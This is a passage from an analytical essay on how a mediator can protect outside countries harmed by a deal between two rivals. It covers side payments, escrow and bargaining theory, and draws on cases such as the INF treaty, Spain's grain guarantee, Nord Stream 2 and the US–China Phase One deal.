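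When every estimate is equally reliable, the correction changes the reported losses but not the ranking of the packages. It can change the ranking when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the mediator estimates a loss of 1.5 for a familiar package, with an error of 1, and a loss of 1 for an option it has just invented, with an error of 4. With the same prior as before, the corrected losses are 1.8 and 2.6, so the familiar package is now the better choice. This matters for redesign because the options a mediator invents usually have the least data behind them.

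The mediator can also have someone else estimate outsiders' losses from the chosen package again from scratch. If the true loss is 3, the new estimate will be 3 on average, because the mediator didn't use it to choose the package. This stops working if the mediator orders new estimates for several packages and again picks the one with the lowest. It can also fail if the second team uses the same trade statistics or the same language model as the first, since the team may then repeat the first one's error. Neither remedy helps with a harm that nobody thought to estimate.

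### Harm that moves to someone else

Storing the weapons deep inside A and B's own territory, the option added earlier, brought the best total to 15. Suppose the storage site is far from C but close to D, a country the mediator has not modelled, and D would lose 6. The true total would then be 9, below the 14 that A and B could reach by destroying the weapons.

The mediator would prefer this site because D is missing from the model. A search for the least harmful package counts any harm to an unlisted country as zero, so it tends to shift harm towards unlisted countries. A mediator that protects C very strictly could make this worse by rejecting packages that harm C a little in favour of ones that harm D a lot.

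As a safeguard, the mediator can trace where the redesign sends whatever it takes away from C, such as weapons, waste or displaced people, and ask who lives there. Destroying a weapon is less likely to harm other outsiders than moving it, though someone may live beside the plant that burns the fuel. The mediator should also update the list of outsiders after every major change to the terms.

### Who belongs on the list?

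It is probably better to list affected outsiders by working from the deal's terms than by starting with countries that seem important. For each option, the mediator can ask who lies within weapons range, who sells the same goods, who lives downstream and who holds an older promise that the deal would break. Language models can suggest further names. *The Empty Chair* (2025) investigates a tool that invents people whose perspectives are missing from a group's discussion, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that policymakers use simulated viewpoints to find people whom a proposal would affect differently. Regional specialists could then remove far-fetched cases and add ones the model missed.

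The list of outsiders has to be limited, because almost any agreement between large states affects almost everyone a little. A and B will want a short list, so the mediator should settle the rule for who is included before there is a draft, when neither rival knows which countries will qualify.

Some of the people affected have a government that does not represent them. C's government might welcome the rent from a new base, while herders near the site lose their grazing land. If the mediator records only the total effect on C, the rent can hide the herders' loss. The same can happen inside A or B. The usual definition of an outsider excludes the negotiators' own citizens because their governments represent them, but a government hardly represents a minority it persecutes.

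The mediator can list such groups separately and consult local researchers or aid organisations. Simulation is likely to be weakest for these groups. *The Empty Chair* reports that language models do worse on minority perspectives and often caricature them, and the copies that Peng and colleagues built were less accurate for poorer and less educated people. It is also unclear whether a stand-in should voice what people say they want or act in their best interests, a distinction that *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) makes. Without a reliable record of what the herders want, someone else has to judge what is good for them. It seems safer to start with losses that need little interpretation, such as the loss of homes, water or physical safety.

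C's government may well see a separate entry for the herders as interference. It has a point, because a mediator that A and B chose has no obvious authority to decide who speaks for C's people. But the entry only keeps the mediator from treating C's rent as proof that nobody was harmed, and does not give the herders a veto.

### Would simple prohibitions work better?

The mediator could rule out certain terms from the start instead of estimating harm. For instance, it could refuse to propose any package that moves weapons closer to a third country. It can check this with a map, without judging how much anyone minds. Underestimating the harm can't get a forbidden package through, and the rule protects D even if nobody has heard of D's concerns. C could also verify for itself that A and B had kept to the rule.

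But such a rule would forbid a site slightly closer to C that C would happily accept, and it would do nothing about lost exports. If the rule set a minimum distance of 500 kilometres, someone would still have to estimate the harm to choose that number, and A and B might choose a site at 510. A prohibition can also block the only agreement that A and B would sign. If that agreement is a ceasefire, C might prefer it, even with the missiles, to a war next door.

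In the worked example, a ban seems to make sense for moving the weapons but not for wide trade. Moving the weapons is worth only 1 unit more to A and B together than destroying them, and the mediator estimates that C would lose 6. If a unit counts equally for everyone, banning the move is a mistake only if C's true loss is below 1. The chance of that is less than 1% if the estimate has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2, before any correction towards a prior. Wide trade is worth 2 more to A and B than narrow trade, and C would lose an estimated 1. With the same error, the chance that C would lose more than A and B gain is about 31%, so A and B would probably lose more from a ban on wide trade than C would gain. For trade, the mediator would do better to keep estimating C's loss, or to use the earlier clause that cuts tariffs on C's goods if C's exports fall.

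## Can rivals pay outsiders for the harm, and what gets in the way?

A and B could keep wide trade and pay C for the exports it loses. A side payment like this can work for any loss that C would accept money for, but someone has to decide how much A and B owe, and A and B then have to pay it.

### Three ways to leave C whole

In the worked example, A and B can pay C for the harm, avoid it, or do some of each, so that C loses nothing.

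| Approach | Joint gain before payment | Payment to C | What A and B keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft and pay for all the harm | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Destroy the weapons, accept intrusive inspections and pay for the remaining harm | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Do the same with narrow trade and pay nothing | 13 | 0 | 13 |

If A and B keep the draft, they gain 1 from moving the weapons but must pay C 6 for the harm. Wide trade is still worthwhile, because they gain 2 from it and owe C only 1.

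If A and B have to compensate C in full, they keep the total that a package produces for all three countries, as long as C doesn't benefit from it. Moving the weapons and choosing intrusive inspections and wide trade gets A and B 16 if they owe C nothing, but only 9 if they have to pay for the harm. Having to pay therefore gives them a selfish reason to destroy the weapons instead.

With other figures, the best deal would use only payment or only harmless terms. If moving the weapons harmed C by only half a unit, A and B would do better to move them and pay. If wide trade harmed C by 3, they would do better with narrow trade. Narrow trade is also better if payment is expensive to arrange. Wide trade adds 2 to the rivals' gains, so they should give it up if compensating C for its loss of 1 would cost them more than 2. Most of the obstacles to payment raise the cost of compensating C.

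### What counts as full compensation?

Full compensation is the smallest payment that leaves C, in its own judgment, as well off as it would have been with no deal. This may be more than the market value of what C loses. If a new base takes a family's pasture, the price of similar land elsewhere may not make up for leaving the valley where their relatives live.

It may also be more than C would pay to prevent the harm, because C can't offer money it doesn't have. Krier notes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He also describes a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. A government that is short of money might likewise accept 2 units today for a loss of 7 over the next decade. C's acceptance is therefore fairly weak evidence that a payment covers the full loss, and the mediator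 should compare the payment with its own estimate of that loss.

Economists call private bargaining over such harms Coasean, after Ronald Coase. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, the parties will reach the most valuable outcome no matter who holds the rights. If C has a right to be free of missiles, A and B would have to pay C at least 6 to move them there, which isn't worth it to them. If A and B have the right to put the missiles where they like, C can pay them between 1 and 6 to destroy the missiles. The weapons are destroyed in both cases, but C is much poorer in the second.

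### When nobody knows the true loss

If A and B promise to compensate C for wide trade, C has a reason to overstate its loss and they have a reason to understate it. If C can also refuse the deal, A and B are in effect buying its consent. The theorem about buyers and sellers in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) then applies, so without a subsidy the three parties may miss a worthwhile deal.

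A mediator could get honest answers if a donor subsidized the deal. A and B would say how much wide trade is worth to them, and C would say how much it would lose. If A and B's figure is at least as high as C's, the mediator would charge A and B the amount C named and pay C the amount they named. Neither side can get a better price by lying, because its price depends only on what the other side says. If the true figures are 2 for A and B and 1 for C, A and B pay 1 and C receives 2. The donor has to supply the missing 1, which is the entire gain from the bargain.

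The theorem has exceptions. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes it as a result about cases where the gains from trade are uncertain. If everyone already accepts that wide trade is worth at least 2 to A and B and costs C at most 1.5, the mediator can propose a payment of 1.75 and nobody has to reveal anything else. The theorem also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to people however rich they are. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that parties with private information can still reach an efficient deal if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will accept.

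Even when nobody can be sure of a gain, a fixed price may do reasonably well. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that it loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the earlier example, where the buyer's and seller's values lie anywhere between 0 and 100, a price of 50 captures three quarters of the gains. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their answers don't affect the price.

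However, C can't veto the deal, whereas a seller can keep the item if the fixed price is below their cost. If C would lose 3 and the fixed payment is 1.75, A and B can sign anyway and leave C 1.25 short. A fixed payment is easier to defend for lost exports than for missiles, because the mediator can estimate lost exports from customs records.

### Payments that depend on what happens

The parties can also agree on a formula now and work out the payment later, when they can see the results. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, designed payments of this kind for large groups whose members affect one another:

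payment to a member = (its own action − the average action) × a price that depends on the outcome

Suppose many firms along a river cut their pollution by an average of 10 tonnes each. The regulator announces a price of $2 a tonne if the river ends up clean and $5 if it ends up dirty. A firm that cuts 14 tonnes receives $8 or $20 for the 4 tonnes above average, and a firm that cuts 6 pays the same amount for falling 4 short. If a firm has private reasons to expect a dirty river, it expects the higher price and cuts more. The regulator benefits from what the firm knows without having to ask.

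Andrei and Garlappi prove that, under their assumptions, these payments lead to the best result possible while everyone's information stays private. The regulator has to know how much society values a better outcome and how the members' actions affect that outcome, but not the members' costs or beliefs. Andrei and Garlappi apply the same idea to an AI arms race, where the price is negative, so firms that invest more than average pay those that invest less.

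The scheme doesn't transfer easily to two rivals and an outsider. It relies on having so many members that none can shift the average. If A and B are the only members, half of any change A makes shows up in the average, so A receives only half the intended reward. A regulator also has to set the price and observe everyone's actions. Most importantly for C, the payments among members add up to zero, which leaves nothing for anyone outside the group.

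A and B could still use the idea of paying according to the outcome. If C's exports to them fall by 10% while those of similar countries fall by 4%, they could pay C for the 6-point difference. C wouldn't have to reveal its expected loss, and the comparison removes some of the effect of a world recession. But C has less reason to look for new customers if A and B compensate it for every lost sale. Basing the payment on the losses of a typical exporter in C's position would restore that incentive, though C might then receive too much or too little.

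### Many people who can each say no

C may be a single government, but the harm often falls on many separate groups, each of which may have a right to refuse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's consent when each person knows only their own gain or loss. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls to zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even if everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

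Compensation can fail when many outsiders must agree to it. Suppose A and B want a naval base worth 2,500 to them and need the consent of 1,000 fishing villages. About half the villages would lose 1 each and the rest 3 each, so A and B could cover the total loss of about 2,000. But a village that would lose 1 can claim 3, since the extra 2 is unlikely to decide whether the project goes ahead. If every village that would lose 1 does this, the claims total 3,000, which is more than the base is worth, and A and B give up.

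Krier considers a similar case, in which a developer needs a whole neighbourhood to agree. He proposes that each homeowner privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software then combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price if the developer accepts. He expects homeowners to be honest, because an inflated figure wouldn't increase their own payment and might prevent the deal.

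It is unclear how this would work if everyone has to agree. The common price would have to satisfy the most demanding homeowner, so one absurd figure could block the project. If the project can go ahead at a lower price, some people will receive less than full compensation. Krier also suggests charging people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration. This seems unfair to an outsider like C, which would be paying to protect itself from a deal it never asked for.

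It may be better to give the villages a right to payment but no veto. An arbitrator could base each payment on records of past catches, and the base could go ahead as long as A and B paid the total. Some villages would get too little and others too much. But the arbitrator could hear appeals afterwards, and no single village could hold up the project.

### Bargains that never settle

Three parties can fail to reach a lasting bargain even if they know everything about one another. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example with two factories, A and B, whose smoke harms a laundry, C. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, set out the profits that the firms can earn separately and together:

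| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close and for the laundry to share its $40,000 with them. Suppose factory A gets $4,750, factory B gets $9,750 and laundry C gets $25,500. B and C have $35,250 between them, but they could earn $36,000 by dropping A. If they do, A can tempt one of them away with a better offer, and the firm left behind can then do the same.

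No other division solves the problem. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B need at least $15,000 together, A and C need $31,000, and B and C need $36,000. These sums total $82,000 but count each firm twice, so the three firms need at least $41,000, and they have only $40,000. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group would leave, and here it is empty. Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009), in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, later reported inefficient outcomes and cycling in experiments.

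In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated that if the firms kept making two-party agreements and split the gains equally each time, A would earn about $4,333 on average, B $9,333 and C $25,333. All three would prefer the original division, so they would be willing to sign a contract with penalties. For example, each factory could owe the laundry $10,000 for every period in which it reopened, and the laundry could owe $20,000 to a factory that it left out of a separate deal. With these penalties, no firm would gain by leaving the agreement.

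The problem also disappears if the factories are liable for the smoke. Guzzini and Palestrini explain that the factories then close, because their smoke costs the laundry $16,000 and they can earn only $15,000 together. In this example, a right to compensation both protects the outsider and makes the outcome stable.

Guzzini and Palestrini show that a fixed cost for each agreement makes endless bargaining less likely, while costs that rise steeply with the number of signatories make it more likely. If every agreement cost $2,000, whether two firms signed or three, A, B and C could divide the remaining $38,000 into $4,000, $9,000 and $25,000, and no pair could do better by leaving. If agreements were free, some pair could do better by leaving, however the three firms divided the money.

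In the missile dispute, C can't bypass one rival by making a separate deal with the other, so this kind of cycle is less of a worry. The danger is that A and B will abandon their deal with C. They keep 14 if they destroy the weapons and pay C 1, but they could get 16 by moving the weapons and paying nothing. A penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation if someone could enforce it.

### Promises that end after the signing

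If A and B move their missiles this year and promise to pay C over the next ten years, they can stop paying once the missiles are in place. Krier recognises this problem even for bargains within a country. A private company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, but no higher authority can make a government keep its promises. Two governments that have just made peace may also be reluctant to punish each other for failing to pay a third.

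Distrust raises the amount that A and B have to promise. If C thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will pay, it might want a promise of 2 to make up for an expected loss of 1. Rivals who mean to keep their word would then pay 2, which is all that wide trade adds to their gains, so they might as well choose narrow trade. If they kept the original draft, they would have to promise 14 of their 15 units. A redesign that reduces the harm therefore also reduces how much C has to trust them.

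Payment in advance removes C's risk, but A and B may worry that C will take the money and obstruct the deal anyway. With escrow, a neutral institution holds the money and releases it when an agreed event occurs, such as the arrival of the first missiles. The institution has to be somewhere that A and B can't seize the funds or pressure the staff. It can release only what they have deposited, so C should insist that, before the harm begins, they deposit enough to cover the full loss.

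Escrow can also secure the redesign. After paying C for wide trade, A and B could still gain 1 by moving the weapons instead of destroying them. To prevent this, they could first deposit 6, which would go to C if they moved the weapons. They would then lose 5 overall by moving them, and C would be no worse off. A and B could get the deposit back once inspectors had watched the weapons being destroyed.

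### Harm that money cannot restore

For some losses, C would consider no payment enough. Money can replace lost exports but not people killed in an accident at a missile base, and a community may refuse any price for a burial ground. Krier thinks bargaining can put a price on diesel fumes, noise or a blocked view, but not on a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, and he wants the state to prohibit such risks outright.

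If no sum would be enough, the mediator should look for terms that avoid the harm, or rule the package out. But C could also call an ordinary loss priceless in order to block a deal or raise the payment. To test the claim, the mediator can look at what C has done before. If C has leased land for foreign bases, it would probably accept payment for another one. If it has repeatedly turned down large offers for the same site, its claim is more convincing.

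Compensation in kind may make up for the harm better than cash. A and B could help C pay for air defences against the missiles, or replace a polluted water supply with a clean one. C may value these things more than the money they cost, especially if it would struggle to buy them itself. But they don't restore what C had before, since air defences may fail and C might reasonably prefer not to need them.

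Small risks are harder to classify. A country that would refuse any payment for a known number of deaths may accept money for a port that slightly raises the risk of accidents, and governments regularly make similar trade-offs when they set safety standards. The mediator should at least describe the risk to C in the terms C uses in its own planning.

### Money that stops at the treasury

The herders who lose their grazing land to a base may see none of the compensation. Suppose the herders lose 5 because of the base and the rest of C loses 2. If A and B pay 7 to C's treasury and the government spends it in the capital, C as a whole breaks even, but the herders are still 5 worse off and the rest of C is 5 better off.

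Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a similar problem with a tax on automation. If the government returns the revenue to firms in equal lump sums, the firms earn as much as they would if they had all agreed to limit automation, but the workers who lost their jobs receive nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on those workers instead, through wage insurance or retraining. The tax still discourages automation, because each firm pays it on every task it automates, however the revenue is spent.

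A and B could likewise pay the herders directly, or pay for new wells and pasture. They would need a list of those affected, and the herders would need some way to challenge it. C's government might object to foreign states paying its citizens, and could tax the money away. If it controls the region completely, A and B may have no safe way to get the money through, and they should avoid the harm instead.

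Direct payments also bring back the problem of many claimants. Requiring a signed release from every herder would be a mistake, because a few could hold up payment to the rest. A standard payment for each lost hectare or animal would be less exact but much quicker.

### Threats made for the sake of payment

Payments can also give A and B a reason to invent a harm. If C pays them 4 to destroy the weapons, both sides do better than if the weapons were moved. But A and B may never have meant to move them, in which case C got nothing for its money and other governments have learned that threatening a neighbour is profitable.

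One response is to limit any payment from C to what the rivals really give up, which is 1 here. A and B would then make nothing from the threat. But only they know the true figure, and they have a reason to claim it is 5. The mediator could check whether the plan to move the weapons appeared in their budgets or military exercises before anyone mentioned payment. It could also offer to cover only costs it can verify, such as the bill for dismantling the weapons.

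Under a stricter policy, the mediator would never arrange payments from an outsider to the rivals. This makes threats less attractive, but if A and B really would move the weapons, C loses 6 because the mediator refused to arrange a payment of 1. A mediator that handles many disputes has more reason to accept such losses than one that handles a single case, because its refusals may discourage future threats, though that may not help C.

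Who should pay depends on who has the right to what. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional because it determines who ends up richer. If C has a recognised right to be free of the harm, A and B have to pay for it and can't charge C for holding back. But that right also creates bad incentives. C might build a town within range of a planned missile base in order to claim more, so A and B should pay only for harm to people and property that were there before the plan became known.

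### Would AI agents remove these obstacles?

Krier thinks AI agents could make Coasean bargaining practical on a huge scale. In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma. Their agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street, and a truck's agent decides whether to pay the family and their neighbours or take another route. Similarly, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a group almost instantly and set a price for a factory's pollution. He suggests such systems might one day help with disputes between states.

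Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to greatly reduce transaction costs in digital markets, meaning the time and money spent finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. They think agents could make it easier to learn what people want, hold them to their commitments and check who they are. But they don't assume that markets will work better, because agents may serve their users badly, withhold information to get a better price, or harm others. For example, if applying for a job takes almost no effort with AI, employers get so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Claims for compensation could swamp A and B in the same way if AI makes them easy to file.

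Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that transaction costs aren't the main barrier in the case they study. In their model, firms replace workers with AI, and the displaced workers then spend less on what the firms sell. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating a task saves a firm 3 but costs the ten firms 5 in lost sales, or 0.5 each. A firm that automates gains 2.5 whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 3 and loses 5, so they are all worse off. Each firm still has a reason to automate, even if it understands this.

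The paper also considers what happens if only some of the firms cooperate. A group of four would count only 2 of the 5 in lost sales, because the other 3 falls on firms outside the group. Each automated task saves 3, so the group would keep automating. A larger group might decide to stop, but each member would gain by breaking the agreement. In the model, a tax equal to the loss each firm imposes on the others solves the problem, which in this example would be 4.5 per task.

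The argument only partly applies to A and B. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume many firms that can't observe how much their competitors automate, whereas two governments can send inspectors to count each other's missiles. But like the group of four, A and B don't count harm to those who haven't joined them, and no tax authority above them can make them pay for it. Krier's system relies on a state whose courts can force a company to pay what its agent promised, and C usually has no enforcement that strong against A and B.

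AI therefore seems most useful for the obstacles that come from a lack of information or time. It could go through customs records, draft a payment formula, trace the herders who lost land and release money from escrow when satellite images show that missiles have moved. It can't make A and B deposit the money. Private information will also remain a problem if C's agent is loyal to C, because the agent then has the same reason to exaggerate as C's government. And if A and B can renegotiate with almost no effort or expense, they may find it easier to drop C from the deal later, so the mediator should secure C's money before they sign.

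## What happened when real deals put outsiders at risk?

Governments have sometimes changed a deal, or paid for its effects, because a country outside the talks objected. In one well-documented case, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles that an earlier draft of their deal would have left within range of other countries, which is roughly what A and B do in the worked example. Outsiders got less from other deals, over grain, gas and soybeans, and sometimes got nothing.

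### The missiles that would have stayed in Asia

In 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to move some of the SS-20s facing Western Europe to Siberia. These mobile missiles carried three nuclear warheads each. Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, opposed the plan at that year's summit of leading industrial democracies because it would have increased the threat to Japan, and Moscow dropped it.

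The problem came back in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. They agreed to remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe but let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. Maynard Glitman, who negotiated on these missiles for the United States, says in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) that the outcome surprised him, because the United States had no such missiles in Asia. The Soviet Union did, and 100 warheads would have let it keep about 33 SS-20s there.

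These terms would have been better for Asia than no deal. Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser to the American secretary of state, put the number of Soviet warheads on such missiles in Asia at about 630, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty*. The Reykjavik terms would have removed around 530 of them. But Japan, China and South Korea stood to lose the chance to be rid of the rest, because Washington would probably have had less reason to bargain over them once the missiles had left Europe.

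Japan lobbied both rivals. In an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny recalled that the Japanese prime minister had cabled Reagan asking for zero warheads worldwide. George Shultz, the secretary of state, argued that this would endanger the treaty, but Reagan adopted the proposal anyway. Japan and China also lobbied Moscow. According to Rowny, they were careful not to dwell on their own safety. They argued that the US Senate would more readily accept a treaty that allowed no missiles at all, since zero is easier to verify than any other number. They also pointed out that mobile missiles kept in Asia could return to threaten Europe.

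On 22 July 1987, Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. He presented this as a concession to Asian countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*. The final treaty, signed that December, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

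### Did easier verification make the change cheap?

Glitman explains why a limit of zero was easier to check. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, inspectors who see one have to make sure it isn't the 101st, whereas any missile they see is a violation if the treaty allows none. Negotiators therefore no longer needed the technical methods they had devised for keeping count.

Weapons and inspections were therefore linked, and a mediator that scored them separately would have missed part of what the rivals could gain by sparing Asia.

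But most of that gain seems to have gone to Washington. The National Security Archive shows from declassified records that by 1987 the Soviets were willing to accept more thorough inspections than the Americans wanted, so simpler inspections were probably worth less to the Soviets. They also had reasons to keep the missiles. Moscow had wanted them to counter American nuclear forces in the region, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Gorbachev moves to revitalise stalling talks*. After one conversation with a Soviet general, Glitman thought that fear of China mattered too.

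Glitman thinks Gorbachev gave way because he could hardly seek friendlier relations with Asia while keeping SS-20s aimed at most of it. Glitman had made this argument to his Soviet counterpart, so he may overrate its influence. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Gorbachev defended the unequal cuts at a Politburo meeting on 9 July as a way to clear Europe of nuclear weapons. The United States had also claimed the right to put its 100 warheads in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory. It lost little by giving up that right, since Glitman found no support for using it and suspected that Moscow knew this.

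Missile counts are a poor measure of how much Moscow gave up in the change. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe a "hugely unequal agreement" that Soviet leaders nevertheless saw as in their country's interest. The Soviet Union also kept its intercontinental missiles, which it could fire at shorter ranges, and Rowny conceded that the threat to Asia had therefore not gone away. Keeping those missiles made the last 33 SS-20s easier for Moscow to give up, but Asia also gained less from the destruction of the SS-20s than the numbers suggest.

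Easier verification probably explains why the change appealed to Washington, and it gave Japan and China an argument that didn't depend on anyone caring about them. It doesn't explain Soviet consent nearly as well.

The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 in May 1991. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. The United States was also worried about missiles in China, which had benefited from the treaty without being bound by it.

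### Guaranteed grain sales to Spain

Spain and Portugal joined the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in January 1986. The United States was the outsider in this deal. Its farmers sold Spain large amounts of corn and sorghum for animal feed, and Spain now had to apply the Community's levies on imported grain. In *Effect of Spain's Entry into the European Community*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, Hiemstra expected Spain's corn imports from outside the Community to fall rapidly by 1995.

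The Americans had a legal claim that Japan had lacked. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), countries "bind" many of their tariffs, promising not to raise them above a stated ceiling. A country that joins a customs union may have to break some of those promises to adopt the common tariff. Article XXIV:6 then requires negotiations over compensation with the exporters affected. Any cut in the same duty elsewhere in the union counts towards the compensation owed. If the talks fail, the procedure in Article XXVIII lets an exporter with the relevant rights withdraw tariff concessions of about equal value, which can make the union more expensive but can't veto it.

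Reagan announced in March 1986 that he would act against the new restrictions, and in a later proclamation he called them unreasonable and a denial of American benefits under GATT (Reagan Library, 1987). By July, the two sides had a temporary truce. The United States suspended planned tariff increases on European wine, cheese, brandy, gin and canned ham (*E.C. Council Approves Farm-Trade Accord with U.S*). The Community dropped its planned response against American corn gluten feed, rice and wheat. The final settlement came on 29 January 1987, hours before another American deadline (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

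In the *European Union Negotiations/GATT Article XXIV:6 Agreement* (1987), the Community promised that Spain would import at least 2 million tonnes of corn and 300,000 tonnes of sorghum a year from outside the Community from 1987 to 1990. The Community could charge a reduced levy on this grain or buy it on the world market itself. It also cut duties on a list of other products. The grain commitment roughly follows Kemp and Wan's idea of holding outside trade steady, but it came a year after the Community had expanded.

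To provide the guarantee, the Community gave up some of its levies and duties. European grain farmers also lost part of a market that Spain's entry would otherwise have opened to them. But the guarantee was weaker than its headline figures, because the regulation that carried it out, published on EUR-Lex, allowed the Community to subtract Spain's imports of certain grain substitutes from the total. The grain also had to be used in Spain, so it couldn't be sent on to the Community's other markets.

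Exporters less powerful than the United States also benefited, because any country outside the Community could supply the grain. Argentina's settlement, the European Community's *Agreement on the conclusion of negotiations* (1988), refers to the same grain quantities for Spain and adds a lower duty on 5,000 tonnes of frozen hake a year. The settlement reserved no share of the grain sales for Argentina, so it still had to compete with American farmers for them.

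As the guarantee neared its end in 1990, the United States planned to act again from 1 January 1991. The Community replied in a GATT document that American rights under Article XXVIII either still existed and had no time limit, or didn't exist, in which case retaliation would be illegal. The two sides also disagreed about which years to use as a baseline. The United States used 1981 to 1983, when it had sold Spain $624 million of corn and sorghum. The Community called those figures irrelevant because the negotiators had worked from later years. The Spanish quotas stayed in place after the dispute, and the Community later wrote them into its commitments under the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization.

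### A fund for Ukraine in place of a different pipeline deal

Nord Stream 2 is a gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. It would have let Russia supply Western Europe without sending gas through Ukraine. Ukraine earned transit fees on the gas that crossed its territory and thought Russia was less likely to attack a country its exports had to cross. The United States opposed the pipeline, while Germany wanted to finish it. By July 2021, the $11 billion project was 98% complete, according to the Kyiv Post's *US, Germany unveil equivocal deal on Nord Stream 2*.

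The two governments settled their dispute that month. They were allies rather than rivals, but Ukraine was an outsider in much the same position as C. *Deal between Germany and the US on Nord Stream 2* (2021), from the Polish state research institute OSW, says their joint statement set out the conditions on which Washington would in effect drop its opposition.

The statement left the pipeline as it was and offered Ukraine some compensation. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes note of agreement between Germany and US* reports that Germany would give $175 million to a new Green Fund for Ukraine, meant to support at least $1 billion of investment in cleaner energy. Germany also promised to act, and to press for European sanctions, if Russia used energy as a weapon. In *Statement by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, Maas (2021) added that Germany and the United States would work to secure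 gas transit through Ukraine for the coming decade.

This cost the signatories little. Germany's grant came to about 1.6% of the pipeline's cost, and the other $825 million was a target that included private money, so nobody owed it to Ukraine. The foreign ministers of Ukraine and Poland rejected the terms the same day, saying they were not enough to make up for the threat to their security. Cleaner energy is useful, but it doesn't replace the security that the transit route gave Ukraine.

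The promise of sanctions was closer to what Ukraine needed. It resembles the conditional clause suggested earlier, under which A and B cut their tariffs if C's exports fall by a set amount. Unlike that clause, though, the German promise didn't specify the trigger or the response. The Kyiv Post called the planned actions "unspecified". The transit promise was weak because it depended on Russia, which hadn't signed anything. The signatories might have done better to let gas flow through the new pipeline only while an agreed volume was still crossing Ukraine. Germany would probably have resisted this, but it could have closed its own end of the pipeline without Russia's consent.

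What would have happened without the deal is uncertain. If Germany and Russia would have opened the pipeline anyway, Ukraine gained a small fund and a vague promise. But if American sanctions could still have stopped the last 2% of construction, Ukraine lost far more than $175 million.

Germany halted the pipeline's certification in February 2022, after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion two days later. The pipeline never operated commercially, and explosions damaged it that September. Russian gas stopped crossing Ukraine at the start of 2025, when the transit contract ran out and Ukraine would not renew it. Germany eventually acted much as it had promised, but by then the threat of losing the pipeline was not enough to stop an invasion. These events don't show that better terms in 2021 would have prevented the war.

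### Promises to buy American

The United States and China paused their trade war in January 2020 with an agreement called Phase One. China promised to increase its imports of American goods and services by $200 billion over two years. Such a promise can easily hurt other countries, because the buyer can keep the promise by switching suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) warned that China might buy considerably less farm produce from Brazil and fewer planes from Airbus.

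*The US–China trade deal and its impact on China’s key trading partners* estimates that German manufacturers, too, could lose sales to American competitors: $1.59 billion in aircraft, $1.28 billion in vehicles and $0.72 billion in industrial machinery.

China could instead have lowered its trade barriers for everyone. *When Elephants Make Peace* (Maliszewska, Freund and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a World Bank simulation. If China opened to everyone, world income would be 0.6% higher than under the purchase commitments, and China's would be nearly 0.5% higher. Income would be 1.1% higher in Latin America and 0.8% higher in Africa, according to a summary on VoxEU.

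On these figures, the redesign looks attractive for China and outsiders, but it's less clear that it would have suited Washington. Under the purchase commitments, American exporters would win some sales that they might lose in open competition, and they would take those sales from other exporters. The simulation also showed both countries doing better under the commitments than if the trade war had escalated, so each had a reason to sign them, despite the harm to outsiders, if nobody proposed the redesign. China then fell far short of its purchase targets, and the diversion of trade from other exporters was probably much smaller than estimated.

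### Soybeans after the 2025 truce

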